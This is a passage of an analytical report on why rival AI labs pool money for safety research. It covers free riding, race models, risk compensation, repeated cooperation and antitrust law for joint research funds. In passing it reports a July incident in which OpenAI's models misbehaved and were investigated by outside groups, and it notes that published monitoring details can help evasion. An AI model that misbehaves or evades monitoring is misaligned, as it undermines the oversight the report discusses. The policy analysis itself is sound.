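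Later work on pollution was, if anything, less favourable to the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But the same two economists found that the programme reduced accidents. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) was a fall of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%. Another method gave a fall of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

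Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is useful for AI. In slides on the accident study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they argued that preventing accidents was fairly cheap and saved a company money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution often required expensive equipment, and some of the pollutants were unregulated, so the company got little back. The joint programme worked better where the companies themselves would have suffered the harm.

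If AI labs behave the same way, they will be more willing to fund research on preventing disasters that people would trace back to a lab, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped design. They will be less interested in slow harms with no obvious culprit. The AI Safety Fund's second round, which emphasized biology and cybersecurity, fits this pattern, though a public funder might well have chosen the same subjects.

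Responsible Care was a code of conduct, not a research fund, so the comparison has limits. A good test for dangerous abilities exists even if the companies that paid for it behave badly, although it does nothing for safety until somebody uses it. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory only in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, after the years covered by the studies above.

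### Cheaper work and more believable results

Labs also have an ordinary business reason to pool money. Suppose four labs each need a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and the test costs $2 million to build. If they work separately, they spend $8 million in total on four similar tests, but if they build one together, each pays $500,000 plus a share of the administrative costs.

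If labs pool money to avoid duplicating work, they should spend it on expensive research that they all need and that none can use to win customers, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. But saving money does not explain why the results should be public, because the four labs would save just as much if they kept the test to themselves. A fund meant only to avoid duplication would look more like the Frontier Model Forum's members-only exchange of threat information. The AI Safety Fund promised public results, so its donors probably wanted more than savings.

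Some duplication is also useful. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, some of Anthropic's tests covered situations that OpenAI's did not. If all the labs had relied on one shared test, they would all have had the same gap.

Companies may also want outside research because people believe it more readily. A lab has an obvious interest in declaring its own model safe. After the July incident, OpenAI relied on more than its own account of why its models had misbehaved. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

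A company with this motive would fund tests, audits and investigations, and would insist on publication. It would care less about theory, which does not show that any particular product is safe. A pooled fund has an advantage here because an evaluator backed by several rivals depends less on any one of them. That advantage disappears if the companies control the process too closely. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said such arrangements are "company-controlled" until the details are firm and public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

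### Influence over standards and laws

Tests developed through safety research may later become legal requirements. A company that helps pay for them may be able to influence what they measure and how hard they are to pass. Companies with this motive are likely to fund benchmarks, risk thresholds and rating systems, and to want seats on the committees that choose projects. The AI Safety Fund partly fits this pattern, since it was mainly for new tests and its first advisory committee included experts from AI companies.

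Such influence can help because the labs know their own models best and may spot a badly designed test. Their competitors are still suspicious. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected in September that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

This motive doesn't explain the Alignment Project well. Learning theory is unlikely to become a compliance test soon, and OpenAI said it had no say in the selection.

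Companies may also hope to persuade lawmakers that new laws are unnecessary. The chemical industry's association gave avoiding costly government intervention as one of its reasons for Responsible Care, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). A company with this aim would announce its spending prominently when regulation seemed likely, and would not need to spend very much.

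The launch of the AI Safety Fund, a few months after the companies' White House commitments, matches that description fairly well. The events of 2026 fit it less well, because pressure for regulation rose sharply after July but the pooled funds did not grow. Kitson reported that OpenAI was by then telling lawmakers it would support several bipartisan proposals on catastrophic AI risks. That would be odd for a company that only wanted to avoid regulation, though OpenAI may prefer some laws to others.

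The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may do more than grants to head off government oversight. It is modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, as is the watchdog for advanced models that the Trump administration was considering in July. If the companies' body opens first, the government may see less need for its own.

### Founders and staff who care

A company might fund safety research to keep employees who are worried about what they are building, even if its managers are not especially worried. In July, more than 1,000 employees of firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter suggesting that society may need a way to gain time to deal with the risks. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning. The letter's signatories are a small share of the workforce, since Google alone employs well over 100,000 people,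 but many of them may be researchers who would be hard to replace.

If a company funds safety research mainly because it is concerned about the outcome, it should be willing to fund work that will never help its products or image, and to keep paying even when the public doesn't notice. OpenAI's grant for outside theoretical research fits this better than most of the spending described here, because it is hard to see how the company would make money from it.

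A company concerned about safety could hire more safety researchers of its own instead of funding outsiders. OpenAI said it funded them because its own approach might turn out to be wrong: "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". Independent teams start from different assumptions, so if the methods used at the big labs stop working on more capable models, one of those teams may already have an alternative.

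### What the labs keep for themselves

Most of the labs' safety work is probably unsuited to pooling, because much of it improves the products they sell. Customers want a model that follows instructions, does not invent facts and does not leak their data. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly as a safety technique, also made chatbots far more useful. A company that pays for such a method has a reason to use it before its rivals do.

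Sharing other research would give away secrets. A study of an unreleased model can reveal the model's capabilities and how the company trained it, and a detailed description of a monitoring system can help someone evade it.

Roughly speaking, OpenAI keeps research that needs its own models and computing, and research that it has to do alongside building new models. It sees more of a role for outsiders in theory and early exploration, where a lab often has no particular advantage. The table applies the two tests, product value and secrecy, to four kinds of research.

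| Research | Would it improve the product? | Would it reveal secrets? | Natural home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Yes | Often | Inside the lab |
| Monitoring unreleased models | Somewhat | Yes | Inside the lab |
| Tests for dangerous biological skills | Very little | Not usually, though the questions may be hazardous | Pooled fund |
| Theory of alignment | Not soon | No | Outside researchers |

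Labs publish some of their safety research without a joint fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. It found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches, according to the summary that Stein-Perlman shared on the forum LessWrong. The 80 papers average a little less than one per company per month.

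In a newer count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. Because this count includes universities and uses a broader definition than the earlier one, its higher total doesn't show that the labs' output rose sharply after 2024. Both counts omit research the companies never published.

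Scientists have tried to identify the research that rivals can safely share. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore and drew up a list of priorities, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). The *Consensus* used the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". Examples included ways to verify that a system meets its specification, standards for managing risk, tests for dangerous abilities, and thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It compared such sharing to the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information while competing for customers.

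After a second meeting in May 2026, the definition became more cautious and now covers research and information on which developers can collaborate with "minimal downside risks". This condition is easier to meet, but a lab may have little reason to pay for something that is merely harmless to share.

The list matches the AI Safety Fund's projects well, since most of them are tests or monitoring methods. But while sharing a test that a company already has may cost almost nothing, developing a new one is a significant expense that each lab would prefer the others to cover. Staff from several frontier labs contributed to the list in 2025, but in a personal capacity, so their employers did not promise to fund any of it.

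### Are the grants just cheap goodwill?

A sceptic would say the companies are mostly buying a good reputation at a low price. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay perhaps $1.25 million, an equal share of the AI Safety Fund, and then point to its support for independent safety research whenever a politician or journalist asked. The chemical industry's association spent millions on advertising after Bhopal for much the same purpose.

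The public record fits this reading well. The companies announced the AI Safety Fund prominently but kept their individual contributions private. The fund's advertised total has not risen since 2023, although the leading labs' revenue has grown enormously. Donors who needed the research to protect themselves would probably have checked whether the sum was still large enough.

OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is harder to dismiss as publicity. It was large compared with the rest of that fund, and OpenAI published the amount. Learning theory is also a strange choice for a company that wants attention. But a large company could easily spend $7.5 million on its image, so the grant does not rule out publicity as the motive.

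What the companies do over several years would be better evidence of their motives. Goodwill depends on announcements, so a company that wants only goodwill has little reason to pay more as the work becomes more expensive, or to keep paying after public attention moves on. A company that fears a rival's accident would help weaker labs use the results. One that wants credible findings would accept studies that embarrass it, and would give researchers access to models before release, when a bad result could still delay a product. A company that mainly wants to save money should be able to name tests it no longer builds itself.

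The wish to influence standards and laws would be the hardest motive to tell apart from goodwill, because both lead to visible spending on respectable projects. The fund's selection records would help, since they could show whether company experts favoured tests that their own models already passed, and whether they turned down proposals that might have led to stricter rules.

A company's motive for funding safety research matters less to a researcher with a grant than to someone planning for the next ten years. SecureBio's virology test is equally useful whether its donors were frightened, sincere or looking for good publicity. But a company that funds research for publicity can stop as soon as it has enough. The Frontier Model Forum could make companies' motives easier to judge by publishing what each one contributes every year.

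## Why rivals pay too little: free riding and racing

A lab can want more safety research and still pay for very little of it, partly because it can free ride on research that other labs fund. The labs are also racing each other, so a lab that moves people and computing power into safety may worry about falling behind.

### Four labs and one research budget

Suppose four labs can all use any safety research that one of them pays for. Their total spending is G, and each lab's benefit is 10·ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm and all amounts are in millions of dollars. Under this formula, each additional million spent is worth less than the one before. Raising the total from $10 million to $20 million is worth $6.9 million to each lab, but the next $6.9 million of benefit requires another $20 million of spending. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what safety research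 is worth to a lab, and the formula mainly keeps the arithmetic simple.

When total funding is $G million, another $1 million of research is worth about $10/G million to each lab. A lab acting alone will pay for it only if 10/G is more than 1, so spending stops at $10 million, whichever labs paid. If the four labs split that total equally, each pays $2.5 million for a benefit of $23.0 million, a net gain of $20.5 million.

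If the labs decide together, they count the benefit to all four. An extra $1 million is worth $40/G million to them, so they keep adding money until G = 40. Each lab pays $10 million and receives 10·ln(40) = $36.9 million, for a net gain of $26.9 million.

Suppose the public also gains 360·ln(G) from the research. Together the labs and the public then gain 400·ln(G), so the best total funding is $400 million. The labs wouldn't fund that by themselves, since each would pay $100 million for a benefit of $59.9 million. Most of the money would have to come from the public, for instance through a government that matches what the labs pay.

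A $40 million pool is only a tenth of the best total, but it achieves 48% of the possible improvement over the labs acting alone, with less than 8% of the extra spending. Benefits minus costs, for the labs and the public together, are $911 million when the labs act alone, $1,436 million with the pool and $1,997 million at the best total. This result depends heavily on the assumption that benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. If a project had to reach $100 million before it produced anything, a $40 million pool would achieve nothing.

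If one lab leaves, the other three count only their own benefits, so they stop funding where 30/G = 1, at $30 million. The lab that left pays nothing and gets a net benefit of 10·ln(30) = $34.0 million, up from $26.9 million, because it saves $10 million and loses only $2.9 million of benefit. The remaining labs have the same incentive to leave.

| Labs in the pool | Total research | What each member keeps | What a member would keep if it left |
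|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $40 million | $26.9 million | $34.0 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $24.0 million | $30.0 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $20.0 million | $23.0 million |

If one of the last two labs in the pool leaves, a single lab pays for $10 million of research and keeps $13.0 million, while its three rivals keep $23.0 million each. The total is then the same as it was without a pool.

### Group size, weak links and best shots

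The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually serve their common interests worse than small ones. In a large group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own payment, the others are less likely to notice if it stops paying, and organising everyone costs more. In the example, labs that act alone fund a total of $10 million whether there are four of them or 40, but the best joint total rises from $40 million to $400 million.

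A small group may also have one member that gains enough to pay by itself. If one of the four labs gained 20·ln(G), twice as much as the others, it would fund $20 million alone and the other three would pay nothing. Olson described this as the small exploiting the great. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, and some are far richer than others. By Olson's reasoning, it is better placed than most industries to fund shared research, though its richest members may end up paying for nearly everything.

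Olson's remedy was to offer something that only paying members receive. The Forum's members-only exchange of threat information works this way. A fund that publishes its results cannot reserve them for donors, so it would have to offer donors something else.

Some public goods depend on the smallest contribution rather than the total. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each citizen builds the seawall along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's protection depends on the height of the wall there. Safeguards against misuse can work the same way. If four labs have models that could help someone make a dangerous virus, a terrorist will use the one with the worst safeguards, and the other three labs' better safeguards will do little to stop the attack.

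The incentives are quite different when each lab's protection depends on the smallest contribution. Suppose each of four labs gets a benefit of 10·ln(m) million dollars, where m is the smallest contribution in millions. If all four pay $10 million, no lab gains by paying less, because it would lower its own protection along with everyone else's. The labs could not do better by deciding jointly. An extra million from each would cost $4 million in total and be worth about 40/m million to them together, so they would also stop at $10 million each. Each lab still needs to be confident that the others will pay as much as it does, because anything it pays above the smallest contribution is wasted.

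However, the lab with the weakest safeguards may be outside the pool; it may be a developer of open-weight models, for example. When one developer cannot or will not pay for good safeguards, the others may gain more by paying for that developer's safeguards than by further improving their own.

Other goods depend on the best contribution. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries around a city, where only one needs to hit the incoming missile. A reliable method for detecting scheming would be similar, because once one team had published it, the second-best method would add little. Free riding is severe here. If the labs act separately, one spends $10 million and the rest wait, although together they would want a single $40 million effort. A pool can pay for that larger effort, or spread the money over several approaches, as the Alignment Project did.

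### When joint research raises spending

The four labs in the example do not compete for customers. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, includes this competition. In its model, two companies first choose how much research to do, then compete by choosing how much to produce. When one company's research lowers its own production cost by $1 per unit, it also lowers the rival's by β dollars, where β ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the spillover.

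They then asked what happens if the companies set their research budgets jointly but still compete for customers. Joint decisions raise research spending if β is more than one half and reduce it if β is less.

The reason is that a company's research lowers its rival's costs but also makes the company a tougher competitor. In the model, the net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1. With β = 0.8 this is +0.6, so the rival benefits. A company that decides alone ignores that benefit and spends less than would be best for the pair. With β = 0.2 it is −0.6, so each company's research takes business from the other, and companies that decide together will agree to do less.

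The result assumes that the two companies are identical, that the price falls in a straight line as output rises, that research is certain to work but becomes steadily more expensive, and that cooperation does not itself increase the spillover. Most importantly, it assumes that research lowers the cost of making a product, which a test of whether a model could help with a biological attack does not do. If research has no effect on sales, a rival can only gain from it, so joint decisions raise spending at any positive spillover, as they do for the four labs.

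The one-half threshold matters more for research that also improves the product, such as training a model to follow instructions. If labs moved this largely secret work into a joint budget, they might spend less in total than they did separately, because none of them would be trying to pull ahead. The size of a pooled fund is therefore a poor measure of whether rivals are doing more research, unless their separate budgets are also public.

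### The race

Lab employees who signed the July letter on slowing AI development acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Felstead quoted a similar concern from OpenAI's charter, that late-stage AI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and suggested joint safety research as one way to avoid such a race.

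*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

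A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If n teams all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e·n), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

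The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races with μ = 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Race | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own skill | All teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 4 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race between AI teams becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Information about rivals' progress also adds danger, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggested joint projects as a way to reduce enmity, which supports pooling research. Joint work could do some harm if it also showed each lab how far along the others were, although the model covers only a single race and leaves no time for the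 labs to negotiate.

The assumption that the first team wins everything may be wrong. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that in many markets this outweighs the advantage of being first. They also argued that drug companies, which benefit from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures. AI companies face much less of this pressure.

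Researchers have tried to separate racing from free riding in newer models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs during the period when AI advances from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, so each lab bears only a third of the danger its speed creates for the industry. This is much the same problem as free riding on research. Labs also race because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize.

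The labs in the model get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083. The common rule requires a reduction of only 0.0025. The prize accounts for 0.075 of the racing lab's threshold, and the rest comes from ordinary impatience and the danger each lab imposes on its rivals.

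The two causes strengthen each other, so the race's share of the problem depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the labs have been made to count the full danger closes only 39%. The race's share also depends on Gan's assumption of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At 25%, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap on average. The figures are useful for comparing the two causes, not for prediction. If the race matters even half as much as they suggest, a pooled fund will solve only part of the problem, because a lab that pays its full share still wants to arrive first.

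Adding competitors makes the problem worse in Gan's model, where two labs put 11% of their computing into making models more capable, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when a fixed amount of resources is split among more companies, each spends a larger part of its share on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

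*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of this reasoning. In the model, a catastrophe harms every company equally, so the harm cancels out when each company compares racing with holding back. Even the risk of an enormous catastrophe then deters nobody. This result holds only if a lab's own decision doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, for example because a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. With only three or four serious competitors, one lab's choice probably does affect that chance, and Gan's version, in which the labs count some of the danger but not enough, seems more realistic.

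Competition can also make companies too slow to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) showed that a company may delay its own release to learn from a rival's experience. The company that waits is free riding on safety information that its rival takes the risk of producing. The paper also found that premature releases become more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike.

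There is also some evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices, and that players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from a board decision at a company like OpenAI, but the result suggests that a shared fund should take particular care to reach labs that are trying to catch up.

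### When safer methods lead to more risk

If the pool produces a better safety method, the labs may use it to move faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines safety research in races between countries that can deploy a new technology before they have learned to control its dangers. When the rivals are holding back the riskiest versions, research that makes those versions safer reduces the total risk less than expected and can even increase it.

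In a hypothetical example, two rivals can each release an older system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster or a newer one with a 20% chance. Both consider 20% too dangerous and release the older system. Then a safety method cuts the newer system's risk to 10%. One rival decides that the newer system's advantage is now worth the risk, and the other follows, so each release carries a 10% risk instead of 2%. If the method had cut the risk to 1%, both would have switched and everyone would have been safer. A safety improvement therefore increases the danger when it is large enough to make rivals switch to the newer system but too small to make that system as safe as the older one.

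The labs in Gan's model also compensate, but not enough to cancel the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the labs did not speed up in response, so they lose about a quarter of the improvement. Making every lab raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance to 54%, even though the labs also put more into capability.

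Gan applied this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement can reduce the danger, but each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

Better safety research may even help rivals slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies and a safe level of capability that rises as safety research advances. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race ahead or keep to the safe level, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

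If the hazard rate above the safe level is constant, pacing can last only when that rate is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the labs' top speed, α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much a rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2 and β = 1, the hazard rate must be at least 0.5 when g is 0.5, but only 0.1 when g is 0.9. When safety research moves almost as fast as the labs can, they lose little by waiting for it, so even a modest hazard is enough to make them wait.

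These results conflict less than they seem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can advance as the safe level rises and take no risk, whereas the countries in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model get a technology that is less dangerous but still not safe. A pooled fund could support research of both kinds. A test that shows when an AI model has become dangerous gives a lab a reason to wait, while a filter that blocks most harmful requests makes a release easier to justify. The filter may still be worth funding, but donors should expect faster releases to offset some of its benefit.

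### Can repeated dealing keep the labs paying?

One objection to the four-lab example is that it happens only once, while real labs deal with each other year after year. There are also few of them, and they care about their reputations. Many small groups have shared costs for decades.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them have a counterpart in the example:

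- each lab trusts the others to do their part
- everyone gains a lot if all cooperate ($26.9 million each)
- a lab does not lose much if it cooperates alone (it would keep $13.0 million)
- a lab does not gain much by taking advantage of the others ($34.0 million)
- everyone does badly if nobody cooperates ($20.5 million each).

If the labs decide only once, trust is not enough, because a lab does better by staying out even when it is certain the other three will pay. Cooperation can last if they face the same decision every year. Suppose each lab pays its $10 million as long as everyone paid the year before, and they all go back to acting alone after a missed payment. A lab that skips a payment gains $7.1 million that year and loses $6.4 million in every later year. If it values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, it will keep paying when δ is at least 7.1/(7.1 + 6.4), or about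 0.53.

An ordinary company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91, which easily meets that condition. But δ also depends on the chance that the race will still be going next year. A lab that sees a 50% chance of it ending by then has a δ of about 0.45 and stops paying. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. The people who expect powerful AI soonest, and who may worry about it most, therefore have the least reason to rely on repeated dealing.

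Slow detection also weakens the arrangement. If the others take two years to notice that a lab has stopped paying, the required δ rises to 0.73. In this example, the condition is harder to meet with fewer labs. Two labs need a δ of 0.61 and ten labs only 0.39, because cooperating with nine others is worth more than cooperating with one. A small group helps mainly because its members can more easily see who has stopped paying.

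The threat to end the pool may not be believable, though. If one lab leaves, the other three keep $24.0 million each by carrying on and only $20.5 million by giving up. They will be inclined to carry on, so the lab that left can collect $34.0 million every year. The absence of Amazon and Meta from the AI Safety Fund's named donors may be an example of this free riding, but the evidence is weak because Amazon has supported the Alignment Project. An all-or-nothing agreement would help. An administrator would return everyone's money unless all four labs paid, so a lab that refused would get $20.5 million instead of $34.0 million, provided the other three did not quietly set up a smaller pool.

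Threats are more credible when carrying them out is in the punisher's interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each company keeps to a safe pace because the other will race if it does not. They found that this works if both companies do better keeping to that pace than racing, and if the danger is not so great that a company would hold back even against a rival that raced. But when companies can hide new models until release, one that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, cooperation then breaks down if the response comes too late.

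Trust matters more when a company cannot easily reverse its decision. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed two companies deciding when to stop. Stopping is permanent, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, so each would prefer to stop second. If each has little faith that the other is rational, both race until disaster. Somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

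A lab that is behind may want something in return for its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes pacts between countries in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Neither side needs an outside enforcer as long as both gain more from keeping the pact than from breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, such a pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them. Among AI companies, the leader could offer safety methods, and would give up less of its advantage than if it shared ways to build stronger models.

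An agreement to pay into a fund is easier to sustain than an agreement to slow down, because an administrator can confirm a bank transfer on the day it arrives, while a lab can hide a training run for months. Concern for their reputations can also keep labs paying if the amounts are public, but the amounts paid into the AI Safety Fund are not. Even when payments are public, a lab can contribute $10 million and cut its own safety research by the same amount without its rivals finding out.

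## What competition law allows rival labs to fund together

A pooled fund is an agreement between competitors, so labs that pay into one have to consider competition law. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Nearly every contract restrains somebody, since a baker who promises a loaf to one customer cannot sell it to another. The Supreme Court has therefore long read the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints.

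Section 1 applies only to agreements. If four labs separately decide to spend more on safety, or to release a model later, they don't violate it, even if each correctly guesses what the others will do.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue too, but most antitrust suits come from businesses and individuals, who can normally collect three times the loss they prove. Reassurance from the government therefore only partly protects a lab.

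### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts apply the per se rule to agreements that almost always harm customers. If two bakeries fix the price of bread, divide the town between them or agree to bake less, a judge will not ask whether they had a good reason. Felstead gave an example from AI in which two labs agree not to undercut each other's prices so that both can afford safety research. That is price fixing, and the good cause would probably not be a defense.

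Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They consider whether the agreement leads to higher prices, worse products or less innovation, and whether its benefits to competition outweigh that harm. Courts also apply this more lenient test to some restrictions that would normally be illegal per se, because a useful joint project could not work without them. Sports teams, for example, could not sell matches without agreeing on the rules of the game.

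When US courts judge an agreement between competitors, they count only its benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, which is an argument to make to Congress rather than a court.

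A lab that defended an agreement by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous could expect the same answer. It would do better to argue that the fund pays for tests nobody would otherwise build, because more research counts as a benefit under the rule of reason.

### A four-lab fund under these rules

Suppose four labs that together hold most of the market each pay $10 million a year into a fund, and an outside administrator gives the money to universities. The table shows the estimated legal risk of five things the labs might agree to.

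| What the labs agree to do | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give grants jointly | Rule of reason | Low |
| Publish the results | Rule of reason | Low |
| Keep out a smaller rival | Usually rule of reason | Low, unless the rival needs the results to compete |
| Tell each other their product plans | Rule of reason, though the exchange may be evidence of a cartel | High |
| Delay their next releases | Possibly per se | Highest |

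The grants pay for research that might not otherwise exist, and each lab can still set its own prices and build what it likes. The grants could harm competition if the labs also agreed to stop their own research on the same subjects, because a single joint effort would then replace four competing ones. Publishing the results also lowers the risk to competition, since competitors outside the fund can use them too.

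A fund does not have to admit everyone. A smaller company that is left out loses little if it can read the published results. It is much worse off if customers or governments start to demand a new test that the fund shares only with its members.

Companies can abuse a safety standard, as makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires in buildings, did in 1980. A private fire-safety association was about to allow plastic conduit in its model code, which many American governments copied into law. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which the law tripled to $11.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

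A fund's administrator will want to know what the labs' next models can do, so that the research arrives in time. But if one lab tells the other three that it will launch in March at a certain price, they can plan around the launch and compete less. Felstead warned that even access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer such plans. A sensible fund would have each lab talk only to the administrator, who would then publish a list of research topics without company names or dates.

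The legal risk rises most when the labs promise to delay releases, because customers then get less than competition would have given them. The labs could argue that the delay is a necessary part of the research project, but researchers can usually study a danger without such a promise. The law firm Holland & Knight made a similar distinction, saying that a court would see an agreement to slow down together very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable.

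### The law for joint research

In 1984, Congress passed a law to reduce the antitrust risk of joint research, after companies complained that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. It extended the law to joint production in 1993. The law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, covers theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead concluded that shared technical benchmarks and joint work on red-teaming methods would probably qualify. A grant fund with a written research programme probably would too.

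Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason. The Act protects companies that make or carry out a contract, so an informal understanding between two research chiefs might not qualify. Its definition of a joint venture also leaves out several kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information on costs, sales or prices that the research does not reasonably require
- restricting how the members market or supply their products
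- dividing a market between competitors
- restricting the members' other research, except where needed to protect what they contribute to the venture.

Members can gain a second protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. The notice identifies the members and describes the venture's aims, and the government publishes a summary. If someone later sues over conduct the notice covers and wins, the members owe the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount, plus the winner's legal costs in either case. If the members win, they may recover their own legal costs.

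This is an easy way for a research fund to reduce its legal risk, but it does not protect a joint delay, because a delay restricts what the members supply. Felstead proposed amending the Act to allow short, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger.

The European Union has a comparable exemption, Regulation 2023/1066, which runs until 2035. It covers research that companies do together, pay one another to do, or jointly commission from a third party such as a university. All the companies must have full access to the final results, and competitors can use the exemption only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest labs might well exceed that share. This would not make their fund illegal, but they would have to show that its benefits justified any harm to competition. An agreement to limit output loses the exemption whatever the companies' market share.

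### What replaced the American guidelines

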